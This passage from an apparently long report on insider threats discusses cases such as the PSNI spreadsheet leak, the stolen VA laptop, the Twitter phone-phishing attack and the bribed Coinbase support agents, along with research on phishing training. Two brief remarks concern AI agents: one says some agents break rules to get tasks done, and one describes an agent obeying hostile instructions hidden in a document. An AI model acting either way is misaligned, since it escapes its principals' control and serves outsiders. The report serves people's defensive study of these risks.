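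The ICO fined the PSNI £750,000 in September 2024. It had first calculated a fine of £5.6 million by multiplying the legal maximum of £17.5 million by 80 percent for seriousness and 40 percent for the size of the organization. It then cut that figure under its policy of reducing fines for public bodies. The ICO's *What price privacy* (2024) explains that it did not want to divert public money from where it was needed. In a statement on the proposed fine, the PSNI accepted the findings but called the penalty regrettable, since it was already struggling to pay for the changes.

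The ICO penalized the PSNI as an organization, and the PSNI did not discipline the staff. It told the ICO that they had followed the process in place. The ICO found the PSNI's failure "clearly negligent" because it should have known the risk and could have dealt with it cheaply. The employees' error was therefore accidental, although their employer was negligent.

### CERT's study of unintentional insiders

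CERT had described this kind of insider ten years earlier, in its 2013 study *Unintentional Insider Threats: A Foundational Study*. The study's definition has four parts:

1. The person is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner.
2. The person has or had authorized access to the organization's network, system or data.
3. The person acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent.
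4. This causes harm, or substantially increases the probability of serious future harm, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information or systems.

Everyone in the table fits the definition. Its third part covers inaction, so it includes the people who approved the file as well as the one who left the worksheet in it. The Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), a follow-up by the same CERT team, explains that the team later added "unwittingly" to the fourth part to stress that such insiders mostly don't understand the effect of what they do.

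The 2013 study separated four types of incident: accidental disclosure, the type that fits the PSNI case; malicious software that an insider lets in after being tricked by an outsider; lost or carelessly discarded paper records; and lost or stolen portable devices. The study had only about three dozen cases, but by July 2014 the collection had grown to 110. Of these, 44 involved phishing or similar deception, which CERT includes because it counts the victims as unintentional insiders.

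The study also listed conditions that might make mistakes more likely, including fatigue, heavy workload, tools that are hard to use, and a poor sense of the risk. Interruptions belong on the list too. The PSNI case shows at least two of the study's conditions. Excel's three dots are easy to overlook, and Vickers-Pearson found that staff worried about sharing data outside the organization but much less about sharing it internally. Neither investigation mentions fatigue. It is unclear whether the workload was heavy, but the PSNI chose to work to tight deadlines. The law allowed twenty working days for a reply, and the PSNI published this one on the third.

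CERT's evidence for these factors is weak. The Software Engineering Institute says to read "contributing factor" as "potential contributing factor", because its research generally hasn't shown what caused the incidents. Organizations seldom report their mistakes, and their reports usually lack detail. CERT also had no comparable records of ordinary working days, as with the sabotage cases.

### Remedies for mistakes

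Most measures against sabotage would have done nothing here. There was no grievance for a manager to notice, and monitoring the personnel system would not have helped because, as Vickers-Pearson points out, the users did only what they had permission to do.

The remedies therefore concern the work itself. Vickers-Pearson made 37 recommendations, and those closest to the incident are:

- a single written procedure for information requests, covering safe file formats and checks for hidden data
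- a clear statement of who signs off the data and what signing off means
- software that examines the contents of outgoing files as well as their labels
- guidance on how to extract data from police systems, and a review of training needs that includes Excel

The ICO similarly wanted the PSNI to send spreadsheets only to requesters who ask for that format, and to have an information officer and then a team leader check each one for hidden data. The PSNI had first responded by releasing everything as PDF files. The ICO judged this inadequate, partly because the law gives requesters some say over the format and partly because the PSNI hadn't written the rule into its main procedure. The PSNI did not have adequate measures in place until June 2024, ten months after the disclosure.

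These checks still depend on people paying attention. A safer design would keep the names out of the working file. Vickers-Pearson suggests that a central team could answer such requests from the PSNI's data warehouse, a shared store of records, without staff in each department downloading their own copies. If the human resources employee had received only counts by rank, a forgotten worksheet would have revealed very little, and a malicious employee would have had less to copy.

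### Should employers punish honest mistakes?

An organization can fix a faulty procedure only if it hears about the mistakes, and the person who made one is often the first to know. An employee who expects to be fired has a reason to delete the email and hope nobody notices. Delay can increase the harm because, as in the PSNI case, every extra minute the list is online gives more people a chance to copy it. Fear of punishment also leads people to hide near misses, such as an extra worksheet found just before release. The Software Engineering Institute recommends a confidential database where people would report their own security mistakes and near misses, modeled on the near-miss records of hospitals and manufacturers.

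American aviation has a longer precedent in the confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for people who promptly report an inadvertent violation. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, found some evidence for this argument in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared nursing units and found that those with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She attributed this to nurses in these units being more willing to report errors, not to their making more of them. The study was small and could not count unreported errors, but it suggests that an employer shouldn't take a low number of reported mistakes as proof of careful work.

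One objection is that "no intent" can excuse carelessness. Anyone handling a list of police officers who face a threat of murder has a duty to be careful, and someone who releases it without learning how the software works may deserve more than retraining. The June 2023 warning strengthens this objection, because it went to the PSNI's information officers and described this exact problem.

One reply is to apply a test popularized by the psychologist James Reason, which asks whether another person with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. Several people at the PSNI missed the worksheet, so replacing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. But the test is too lenient in an office where everyone is careless. There, the managers who set the standard have to be judged instead. The ICO's fine did this only in part, because it came out of a public budget and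 held no manager personally responsible.

The absence of malice doesn't settle whether discipline is fair. CERT's unintentional category includes people who knowingly break a rule. Its example is a guard who doesn't check badges and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. The guard is negligent, and an employer can discipline him without discouraging anyone from admitting an honest mistake. Unlike the PSNI's staff, he knew he was skipping a check. An information officer who had read the June warning and ignored it would be closer to the guard, but the PSNI could not show that it had required anyone to read the warning.

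## Negligence: the stolen Veterans Affairs laptop

On May 3, 2006, a burglar took a laptop and an external hard drive from the Maryland home of a data analyst at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides benefits and health care to veterans. The drive probably held the names and birth dates of about 26.5 million veterans, and Social Security numbers for most of them. The laptop was the analyst's own and held none of the department's data. He had copied the files to the drive deliberately, so this was not a slip like the one at the Northern Ireland police, but unlike Davis Lu, he intended no harm. The fullest account is *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information* (2006), which the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published ten weeks after the burglary.

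### Why he took the data home

The analyst held a senior civil-service grade and had worked at the department for 34 years, according to Government Executive's *VA treated data breach with 'indifference'* (2006). He analyzed databases of millions of records, and his position description called for him to start projects on his own initiative. His managers called him dedicated and meticulous. They gave him the top performance rating, "Outstanding", and a cash award five months before the burglary.

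Much of the data on the drive was for what he called his "fascination project". The department had surveyed veterans in 2001, and critics doubted that the answers were reliable. For part of the survey, a contractor had drawn 14,000 names from the department's files and reached about 7,000 of them, but it handed over the Social Security numbers of all 14,000. The analyst wanted to work out which 7,000 had answered and check their answers against the department's own records. He matched telephone numbers from the survey to the files, then looked up names by number in an online directory. He began in 2003 and worked at home because the matching took more time than he had at the office. He never produced a list he trusted, and he could not recall working on the project in 2006.

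He told investigators that he used the largest file, the January 2006 extract of 26 million records, to find the Social Security numbers of people the Defense Department had listed as exposed to mustard gas and other substances, so that the VA could contact them. A project manager confirmed assigning him that work. So he was doing his job at home as well as pursuing a hobby, but the VA Office of Inspector General concluded that neither gave him an official need to have the data there.

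The employee told investigators that he had taken personal data home since 2003 without asking anyone. In 2004 and 2005 he did some of this on a department laptop, and he said his supervisors knew about that. After returning it in January 2006, he continued with his own equipment. He did not encrypt or password-protect the drive, but he hid it in a different part of the house from his laptop and never went online while it was connected.

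### What the rules forbade

When the Department of Veterans Affairs (2006) announced the loss on May 22, it said that taking the data home was "in violation of our policies". Investigators found no VA rule that prohibited staff from removing protected information from the office, required them to get permission first, or barred them from storing it on their own computers. They also found no rule requiring encryption or a password on portable devices.

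The closest rule was in a 1998 handbook on requests for records, which told managers to set up procedures to keep floppy disks of personal data from leaving government buildings without authorization. Investigators found no sign that managers had ever done so, and nobody they interviewed knew of such a procedure. The policy on working from home banned only classified information, which most VA staff never handle. It let employees access personal records from home if they agreed to protect them, but it didn't specify how.

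Supervisors told investigators that they would never have let the analyst take so much data home. But PLANSPONSOR's *Laptop with Veteran Information Recovered* describes documents obtained by the Associated Press that show three approvals from 2002. One gave him access to millions of Social Security numbers, another let him use data-analysis software at home, and a third let him take a laptop out of the building. None of them clearly covers copying 26 million records to a private hard drive four years later, but they suggest that the department treated working on sensitive data at home as normal, at least for him.

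### Thirteen days

The analyst started calling the department as soon as he got home and found the equipment gone. The first official he reached was on a train, remembered hearing only that personal property had been stolen, and told him to deal with the local police. Michael McLendon, the deputy assistant secretary two levels above the analyst, told him to take the next day off and never spoke to him about the theft again. That evening the project manager learned that the drive probably held a copy of the main veterans' database. A month earlier the analyst had emailed him that the latest extract contained 26,503,436 records.

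On May 5 the office's information security officer interviewed the analyst, but after three or four minutes found him too flustered to follow and asked for a written account. While editing that account, the officer wrongly reported that the thief had also taken the analyst's CDs and flash drive. The mistake was serious because the CDs and flash drive were still in the house and would have shown what the stolen drive contained. McLendon then rewrote the report, adding that the file format made most of the data hard to read. Investigators later opened some of the files without the special software.

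The report went up the hierarchy without a count of the veterans affected. The chief of staff wrote "20k records" on his copy, and the deputy secretary understood the loss to be about that size. The chief of staff asked the department's lawyers whether the VA had to notify anyone, set no deadline, and waited six days. Meanwhile the security operations center, which is supposed to assess such incidents, spent twelve days on the case. It then referred it back to the officer who had reported it, because he was also the office's privacy officer.

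The Inspector General's staff learned the scale of the loss in a single interview with the analyst on May 15. The secretary heard on May 16 and the public on May 22. The local police had spent 13 days investigating the theft as an ordinary burglary, and the review concluded that valuable forensic evidence had most likely been lost.

Dennis Duffy, the acting assistant secretary who briefed the chief of staff, said he had not seen the loss as a crisis, because he thought it involved about 20,000 survey participants and 6,000 people on the mustard gas list. Even a loss of that size would have affected nearly three times as many people as the Northern Ireland police exposed.

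### Who was to blame

The VA Office of Inspector General held the analyst "personally accountable" for "extremely poor judgment", and held the managers and security officials responsible for the delay. It found that no one had violated a policy in handling his report, but it recommended that the secretary take whatever action he thought appropriate against those involved. A federal prosecutor declined to charge the analyst for taking the data home. According to PLANSPONSOR, the department fired him for being "grossly negligent". The inspector general's review, dated July 11, mentions only that the department had proposed administrative action.

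Some members of Congress thought the department was blaming one employee too much. Fox News' *Lawmakers raise concerns about veterans ID theft* quotes Representative Bob Filner accusing it of trying to "pin it on this one guy". The secretary, Jim Nicholson, admitted to "real deficiencies" in how the VA handled personal data (Smith, 2006).

The review supports Filner more than its conclusion about the analyst suggests. The analyst's first-line supervisor admitted he had no idea what projects the analyst was working on or how large the databases were. He had become the analyst's supervisor in a reshuffle caused by a feud between Duffy and McLendon. The Inspector General had also listed information security among the department's major management challenges in each of the previous six years. If negligence means taking a known risk, there is better evidence that the department's leaders knew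 of the risk than that the analyst did.

### What separates negligence from error and malice

The Northern Ireland employee who overlooked a worksheet would have stopped if a colleague had pointed it out. A negligent insider knows about the risk, or would after a moment's thought, but goes ahead because the risk seems small or the work seems more important. Telling them about the risk may therefore not change what they do.

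The analyst's precautions are the best evidence of what he knew. He hid the hard drive and kept it off the internet, so he had thought about thieves and hackers. Security researchers call homemade measures like these "shadow security", and the people who use them often care about protecting data but have no official way to do it. He also told investigators that he had taken physical security for granted, which suggests that he did not take the risk of theft very seriously. According to the official on the train, he said on the day of the burglary that it could be "a career-ending incident", but this is weaker evidence because the drive was already gone.

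Criminal lawyers would divide the category further. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person who consciously disregards a substantial risk is reckless, and a person who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent. Security practitioners call both negligent. The difference matters for discipline, because only the reckless person weighed the danger and accepted it.

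Malice depends on what the person wanted, and the size of the loss is little evidence of that. The Northern Ireland error frightened thousands of people. The VA lost nearly 2,800 times as many records, but probably nobody's data was exposed. An unnamed person handed the equipment to the FBI in Baltimore in June, and forensic tests left investigators highly confident that nobody had opened the files. The analyst was lucky, but his conduct would have been just as careless if a criminal had sold the data.

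In *Analysis of End User Security Behaviors* (2005), Jeffrey Stanton and colleagues sorted what employees do with computers into six types, according to intention and the technical expertise involved.

| Intention | High expertise | Low expertise |
|---|---|---|
| To harm | Intentional destruction, such as breaking into protected files to steal a trade secret | Detrimental misuse, such as sending spam for a private business from a work account |
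| Neither | Dangerous tinkering, such as setting up a wireless connection that lets in outsiders | Naive mistakes, such as choosing "password" as a password |
| To protect | Aware assurance, such as spotting a hidden program on one's own machine | Basic hygiene, such as refusing to give a caller one's password |

The analyst belongs under dangerous tinkering. The scheme is useful because it shows that training, the usual remedy for naive mistakes, does little for an expert. But it does not record whether the person knew about the risk. An expert can make an honest slip, and a novice can share a password knowing that the rules forbid it.

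### Breaking the rules to get the work done

Clay Posey, an information systems researcher, and Mindy Shoss, a psychologist, studied this kind of knowing violation. *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress* (2022) describes how they asked more than 330 remote employees in many industries to report their stress and their compliance with security rules each day for ten workdays. They also interviewed 36 professionals whom the pandemic had forced to work from home.

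In those ten days, 67 percent of the participants broke a security rule at least once, and on average people failed to comply in one of every 20 tasks. In 85 percent of the cases where they knowingly broke a rule, they said they did it to do their own job better, to get something they needed, or to help others with their work. In 3 percent, they said they wanted to cause harm. Honest employees commonly break rules to finish a task, and some AI agents do it too.

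People were also more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stress. Some of that stress came from the security rules, when employees feared that following them would take time or felt their employer was constantly watching them. Daily reports are better evidence than a single survey because they let researchers compare good and bad days. Still, a heavy workload might cause both the stress and the rule-breaking.

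The 3 percent figure is probably too low, since an employee who was harming the company would have good reason not to tell a researcher. The study also could not count violations that people didn't notice, so it is little help in estimating how common honest mistakes are. Verizon's breach data contain a larger share of bad motives, with money behind a third of misuse cases. The two results are compatible because most shortcuts cause no breach and never enter a breach database, whereas an employee who sets out to steal data usually causes one. An employer that looks only at its incidents will therefore overestimate what share of its rule-breakers are malicious.

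### The ChatGPT uploads at CISA

A disputed case from CISA similarly depends on whether the insider had permission. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then the agency's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT* summarizes the account, which came from unnamed officials. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". The uploads set off automated alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether they had done any damage but has not made the outcome public.

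The department blocked ChatGPT for most staff, but Gottumukkala had an exception. One official told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get it and then abused it. CISA's spokeswoman said he had permission to use the tool "with DHS controls in place", that his use was short-term and limited, and that he last used it in mid-July 2025 under a temporary exception granted to some employees. Lacsina's *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT* dates the alerts to August, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the alerts came some time after the uploads.

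Whether this was negligence depends on what the exception covered. Permission to use a chatbot does not automatically include permission to give it marked documents, just as the analyst's access to a database did not entitle him to keep a copy at home. If the exception did cover such documents, Gottumukkala broke no rule, and the judgment to question is the approver's. In a letter of February 5, 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for the records that would settle this. He wanted to know the reason for the exception, its intended and actual scope, and any guidance that came with it (Grassley 2026).

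### Rules, tools and discipline

The VA Office of Inspector General recommended a single policy on protected data that was clear and easy for staff to find. When its investigators searched the department's internal website for "Cyber Security Training", they got more than 100,000 results. One link gave the answers to the training questions and let employees print a certificate without opening the course.

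A rule also has to leave people a way to do their work. Posey and Shoss advise employers to involve staff in writing and testing security rules, to tell them what to do when a rule conflicts with a task, and to count compliance as part of the workload. Copying 26 million records should still be difficult, even for someone with a good reason. The analyst needed a way to run his matching on the department's own computers, from home if necessary, without making a copy.

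Approved tools provide such a way. Homeland Security's own chatbot, DHSChat, keeps data inside federal systems, according to Lacsina. But an approved tool works only if employees find it good enough, and the acting director reportedly pressed for the public chatbot.

Many hospitals use a graded approach to discipline called "just culture", which the safety consultant David Marx popularized. Managers support a person who made an honest error and look for the flaw that allowed it. They coach someone who took a risk without recognizing it, or who wrongly thought it justified, and remove whatever made the shortcut attractive. They punish someone who consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable danger. The analyst falls between the last two categories. His long experience with sensitive data counts against him, but he broke no written rule, and by his account his supervisors knew he took personal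 data home on the department's laptop.

Discipline helps most when the rule is clear, staff can follow it and still do their jobs, and the employer enforces it against senior people as well as junior ones. Without those conditions, it tends to be arbitrary. If violations were as common as Posey and Shoss found, an employer that punished every one would have to discipline two-thirds of its remote staff within two weeks. In practice it will punish the few whose shortcuts end badly, which teaches the others to avoid being noticed.

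Punishing negligence, like punishing honest mistakes, can discourage people from reporting themselves. The VA learned of its loss only because the analyst told it, and an employee who had watched him lose his job might report a stolen laptop to the police and never mention the hard drive. An employee who expects punishment for using ChatGPT at work can retype a document on a personal phone, where the employer's alerts would probably miss it. Severe penalties are better reserved for people who conceal a loss or repeat a violation after a warning.

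In January 2007, after the VA had issued new policies and ordered all its staff to retake security training, an IT specialist at its medical center in Birmingham, Alabama, reported an external hard drive missing. He had used the department-owned drive to back up research data, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigation, Loss of VA Information, VA Medical Center, Birmingham, AL*.

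## Compromise: the Twitter phone-phishing attack of 2020

On July 15, 2020, a group of young hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Apple and others and used them to advertise a bitcoin scam. They got in by calling Twitter employees, posing as the company's IT help desk and tricking them into giving up their passwords. Unlike the Veterans Affairs analyst, who put data at risk by his own choice, these employees were compromised insiders, because someone else had taken control of their access.

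The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) investigated because it regulates cryptocurrency companies, and the hackers had hijacked several of those companies' Twitter accounts. It published its report that October.

### How the callers got in

The calls began on the afternoon of July 14. According to the regulator's description, quoted in TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*, the callers claimed to be following up on a problem the employee had reported with the VPN, the encrypted connection that remote staff use to reach a company's network. The story was plausible because VPN problems had been common since Twitter's staff started working from home that March. The callers also knew personal details about the employees, which they had probably collected from LinkedIn and similar sites, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began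 With Stolen VPN Credentials*.

The hackers sent employees to a website that looked identical to Twitter's VPN login page and had a similar address. As an employee typed in a username and password, the hackers entered them on the real page. Twitter's system then asked the employee, by phone, to confirm the login, and some employees did. This second check, a form of multifactor authentication, failed because those employees expected the request and could not see that someone else's login had caused it.

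The hackers first fooled an employee who had no access to the tools that control users' accounts. They used that employee's login to read internal web pages about Twitter's systems and find out who did have access. On July 15 they called those people, including some who handled sensitive legal requests. Four employees in all gave up their credentials (Cooley, 2020, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*).

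At first the hackers wanted usernames to sell. Short names that early users registered are sold on a black market, and one buyer, Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for a single account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Shortly before 2 p.m. the hackers took over several such accounts and posted screenshots of Twitter's internal tool. They then moved on to the accounts of cryptocurrency companies, including the exchange Coinbase, and finally to those of celebrities and politicians, where they posted promises to double any bitcoin that people sent.

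Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that the hackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of 7. They collected about $118,000 in bitcoin before Twitter shut them out at 8:41 that evening. According to CyberScoop's *Twitter hacker pleads guilty, sentenced to 3 years*, the ringleader, Graham Ivan Clark, was 17 at the time and later accepted three years in a juvenile facility.

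### The weaknesses the regulator named

DFS blamed Twitter's security far more than the employees. Accounts of its report by CPO Magazine, Cooley and the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, in *Is NYDFS Targeting Social Media for Its Next Round of Cyber Regulations?* (2020), list these weaknesses:

- Twitter had had no chief information security officer since December 2019.
- It had added no significant safeguards after its staff began working from home, although regulators had warned publicly about the risks.
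- It did not restrict access to its internal tools tightly enough, and relied on a confirmation by phone to protect them.
- It did not monitor its systems adequately.

The lack of a security chief is the least convincing of these explanations, since companies that have one also lose passwords to callers. The weak protection of the account tools matters more. DFS believed that Twitter could have stopped the attack by requiring a physical login key or a second employee's approval for powerful actions. A second approver would have made the attack harder, but the hackers had already fooled four people and might have supplied the approval themselves.

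The hackers downloaded users' data seven times, but CPO Magazine reports that another 52 requests failed because Twitter followed up such requests manually. This kind of check still works when a thief controls an employee's account, as long as the thief doesn't also control the follow-up.

Some employees recognized the fraud and reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud team. TechTarget notes that DFS did not establish what the team did with the reports. If the reports arrived early enough, a warning to all staff that afternoon might have protected the people the hackers called the next day.

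### Were the employees careless?

The hackers were outsiders who had gained an insider's access, so whether the attack counts as an insider incident depends on the purpose of the classification. Verizon would count the attack as external because it wants to know who attacked. The Software Engineering Institute would count the four employees as unintentional insiders because it wants to know which conduct an employer could have influenced.

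Its researchers also distinguished attacks by what the outsider gains. Of their 44 cases of phishing and similar deception, 23 involved malicious software and 21 involved stolen credentials or the like. Fifteen of those 21 had a single stage, in which the attacker used what the first victim gave up. The Twitter attack was like the other six, in which the attacker used one victim to find the next. The first employee's password gave no access to the account tools, so it did harm mostly by helping the hackers choose whom to call.

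It is harder to judge whether the four were careful. The caller knew things about them, the VPN did keep failing, the page looked right, and the confirmation request arrived when it should have. But the web address was wrong, and colleagues reported similar calls. James Reason's test has a mixed result, because some people with the same training made the mistake and others did not. An employee who had doubts and confirmed anyway would be closer to negligence than one who had none, but the public accounts don't describe each employee's conversation.

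For several days, Twitter's managers had to respond to the attack without knowing whether an employee had deliberately helped the hackers. On the night of the attack, Joseph Cox (2020), in Motherboard's *Hackers Convinced Twitter Employee to Help Them Hijack Accounts*, reported an anonymous source's claim that the hackers had paid an insider. DFS later found "no evidence the Twitter employees knowingly aided the Hackers" (quoted in SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*). Reports from other employees who had received the calls also support the conclusion that the hackers used deception.

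### Masqueraders and traitors

Computer security researchers had terms for this problem long before the industry began to speak of compromised insiders. James Anderson's 1980 report, *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*, described the masquerader, an outsider or employee who uses another person's credentials. *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (Malek Ben Salem, Shlomo Hershkop and Salvatore Stolfo, 2008) distinguished masqueraders from traitors, legitimate users who turn their own access against the organization. By these definitions, the callers who phished Twitter's employees were masqueraders, while Davis Lu at Eaton was a traitor.

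The distinction was useful for working out how to catch each of them. A masquerader has the victim's password but not the victim's habits, so he may search for files the victim would go to directly, or use commands that are unusual for the victim. A traitor knows the systems and can do damage while behaving much as usual.

Matthias Schonlau and colleagues tested whether software could notice the difference in habits in *Computer Intrusion* (2001). They recorded 15,000 commands from each of 70 users, then inserted stretches of 20 users' commands into the records of the other 50. The most sensitive of six statistical methods caught about 70 percent of the inserted blocks, but also flagged nearly 7 percent of the genuine ones. In a company with thousands of staff, that rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. The test may also have been too easy or too hard, because the inserted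 commands came from people doing their ordinary work, who weren't attacking anything or trying to blend in.

The terms "traitor" and "masquerader" don't fit every case. An employee who sells her password is a traitor who lets in a masquerader, and the login records may look exactly as they would if the password had been stolen. Neither term describes a clerk who makes a payment because a caller pretends to be her boss, or an AI agent that obeys hostile instructions hidden in a document it reads. In both cases, the account's rightful user does the work and the outsider supplies only the instruction.

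### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, whose Twitter account the hackers hijacked in 2020, later suffered a different kind of insider attack. On May 11, 2025, it received a ransom demand from someone who claimed to have customer records and internal documents. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the sender claimed to have paid overseas support contractors to extract them.

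Coinbase confirmed much of this in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Molly White quotes in her newsletter. Coinbase wrote that the attacker seemed to have obtained the data by "paying multiple contractors or employees working in support roles" abroad. These people were recruited insiders. They used their own logins to open records their jobs allowed them to see, and they knew the person paying them had no right to the data.

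Coinbase said that the thieves had obtained data on less than 1 percent of its users, and no passwords, private keys or funds. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) explains that the thieves wanted the data to make their deceptions convincing. A caller who knows a customer's details can pass for Coinbase, just as the callers at Twitter had passed for the help desk. Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who had sent money to the attackers. It refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to an arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025) reports that Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that Coinbase's chief executive announced in December that police in India had arrested a former support agent.

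White reports that the support agents earned less than $5,000 a year. If so, a bribe that was trivial to the thieves could have exceeded an agent's annual pay. That doesn't excuse the agents, but a company that gives such low-paid workers access to wealthy customers' details could foresee the risk.

### What a password reset can fix

Twitter could end the attack by cutting off the stolen logins. It revoked access to its internal systems, and once it had given the four employees new credentials, only they would control their accounts again. The employees themselves didn't have to change, except perhaps to become more wary of callers.

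Resetting passwords or requiring a stronger login method would not have helped Coinbase, because the bribed agents were using their own logins. Coinbase had to find the agents and remove them. Its *Notice of Data Breach* reports that the company's own monitoring detected the improper access. According to Paganini, this happened in the months before the ransom demand and the company dismissed those involved, but they had already taken the data.

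Dismissing a bribed agent also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the outsider who paid the bribe can approach another agent. Coinbase needed to make each agent less worth bribing. An employer can do this by showing agents a customer's record only while that customer has an open request, hiding fields they don't need, and investigating anyone who opens far more records than the work requires. Better pay might help too. These measures would not have been enough at Twitter, which urgently needed to get the callers out.

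Even when a password is stolen, resetting it only stops further use. It doesn't make the messages the hackers had already read private again, and it would miss any hidden accounts they had created, like the "unknown access paths" that CERT found in its sabotage cases. Twitter couldn't be sure at first which accounts were safe, so it restricted its tools for staff in general. Two weeks later, it was still warning users of slower support, and its data-download feature was still off.

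An employer that mistakes a bribed agent for a phishing victim leaves him with his job and his access. If it instead treats a phishing victim as a traitor, it loses an honest employee and discourages her colleagues from reporting suspicious calls.

### Does phishing training work?

Employers often respond to an attack like Twitter's by training their staff. Cooley concluded from the DFS findings that regular training in recognizing such attacks was "critical". Two common forms are a yearly course and embedded training, in which the employer sends fake phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks.

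Early field experiments gave some support to training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes several of them. In one, Jansson and von Solms (2013) sent simulated phishing emails with embedded training to all 25,579 email users at a South African institution over two weeks. Jensen, Dinger and colleagues (2017) trained some of a group of 355 university students and staff, then sent the whole group a fake request for their credentials ten days later. People who had learned to pause and think about a message were less likely to fall for it than people who had learned a list of rules or received no further training. Both experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about whether the effect lasts.

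Longer studies have been less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a large company in which some employees who fell for a simulated phishing email saw a voluntary training page. The page did not make them better at spotting later emails. In the group with the training, 801 employees fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. Poor material is an unlikely explanation, since a specialist company designed it according to accepted guidelines. In a later questionnaire, some employees said the page had made them feel protected, which suggests it may have left them less careful.

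Grant Ho and colleagues ran the largest randomized test of both forms, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of embedded training or to none, and checked when each had last completed the required yearly course.

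Employees who had recently taken the yearly course were not significantly less likely to fall for a phishing email. Embedded training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered much more. Under 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once.

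One reason is that few people read the lesson. In three-quarters of cases, employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and in a third they closed it immediately. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fall for later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) attributes most of the benefit of embedded training to the reminder that phishing exists, and little to the content.

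A drop of 1.7 points offers very little protection against an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose an email fools 10 percent of untrained employees and 8.3 percent of trained ones, and employees respond independently. An attacker who emails 50 people will fool at least one 99.5 percent of the time if they are untrained, and 98.7 percent of the time if they are trained.

These studies measured clicks on emails, but Twitter's employees were talking to a live caller who could answer their doubts, so training might work better or worse against that kind of attack. Click rates also don't show whether employees reported the emails, and reporting may be the strongest argument for training. *Phishing in Organizations* found that employees who reported suspicious emails could, together, detect new campaigns quickly enough to be useful. Even though an attacker needs to fool only one person,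 a few reports can be enough to alert the employer, if somebody acts on them.

### Logins that work only on the real site

After the attack, Twitter announced more phishing exercises. It also sent physical security keys to its 5,500 employees around the world, then switched off the older ways of confirming a login. TechTarget's *Twitter details internal Yubico security key rollout* reports that about 90 percent of employees had enrolled by the deadline and the rest enrolled within another month.

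A security key is a small device that creates a separate secret for each website where its owner enrolls it. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the browser tells the key which address it is visiting, and the key answers using the secret for that address. If a caller sends an employee to a lookalike address, the key has no secret for it and gives no usable answer, so even an employee who believes the caller cannot hand over a working login. This is why, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, such keys resist phishing far better than codes sent by text message.

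An attack on the internet company Cloudflare came close to testing this. Cloudflare (2022), in *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it*, describes text messages that sent at least 76 employees to a fake login page. Three of them entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in with them because Cloudflare required security keys. Attackers used similar messages to break into Twilio, another technology company, at around the same time. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that, as far as it knew, none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account phished since it began requiring keys. Google had an interest in the claim because it was about to start selling its own keys, but the failed attack on Cloudflare is consistent with it.

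Security keys have weaknesses too. Employees lose them, and if the help desk will replace a key for anybody with a convincing story, an attacker can get in by calling the help desk and impersonating an employee. Malicious software on a laptop can also steal a session after the employee has logged in properly. Keys don't stop a bribed support agent either, because he can log in with his own.

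## Contested intent: the San Francisco administrator who withheld the passwords

On July 9, 2008, San Francisco's technology department told Terry Childs, the engineer who had built and run the city's computer network, that it was reassigning him, and asked him for the passwords. He gave false ones. The network kept working, but nobody else could administer it for twelve days. A jury later convicted him of a felony. Investigators at Twitter had to find out who was behind the logins, but nobody doubted that Childs had acted alone and on purpose. People who agreed on nearly everything he had done still disagreed about why. The fullest account is the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), which upheld his conviction.

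### How one engineer came to hold the only passwords

Childs joined the department in 2003, and in 2005 it assigned him to build FiberWAN, a fiber-optic network that would connect most of the city's offices. At first his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, also had the password. When Ybanez came back from another assignment in the spring of 2007, the password had changed, and the backups of the configurations, which tell each device on the network how to handle traffic, were gone from a server that other engineers could use. Childs would not give Ybanez the new password because he feared Ybanez would pass it to management.

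Their manager, Herbert Tong, soon learned that only Childs could administer the network. He knew this was dangerous, but he was under pressure to finish the project and thought Childs might work less if challenged. When Childs took a long vacation, he left Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to show that he had not used them.

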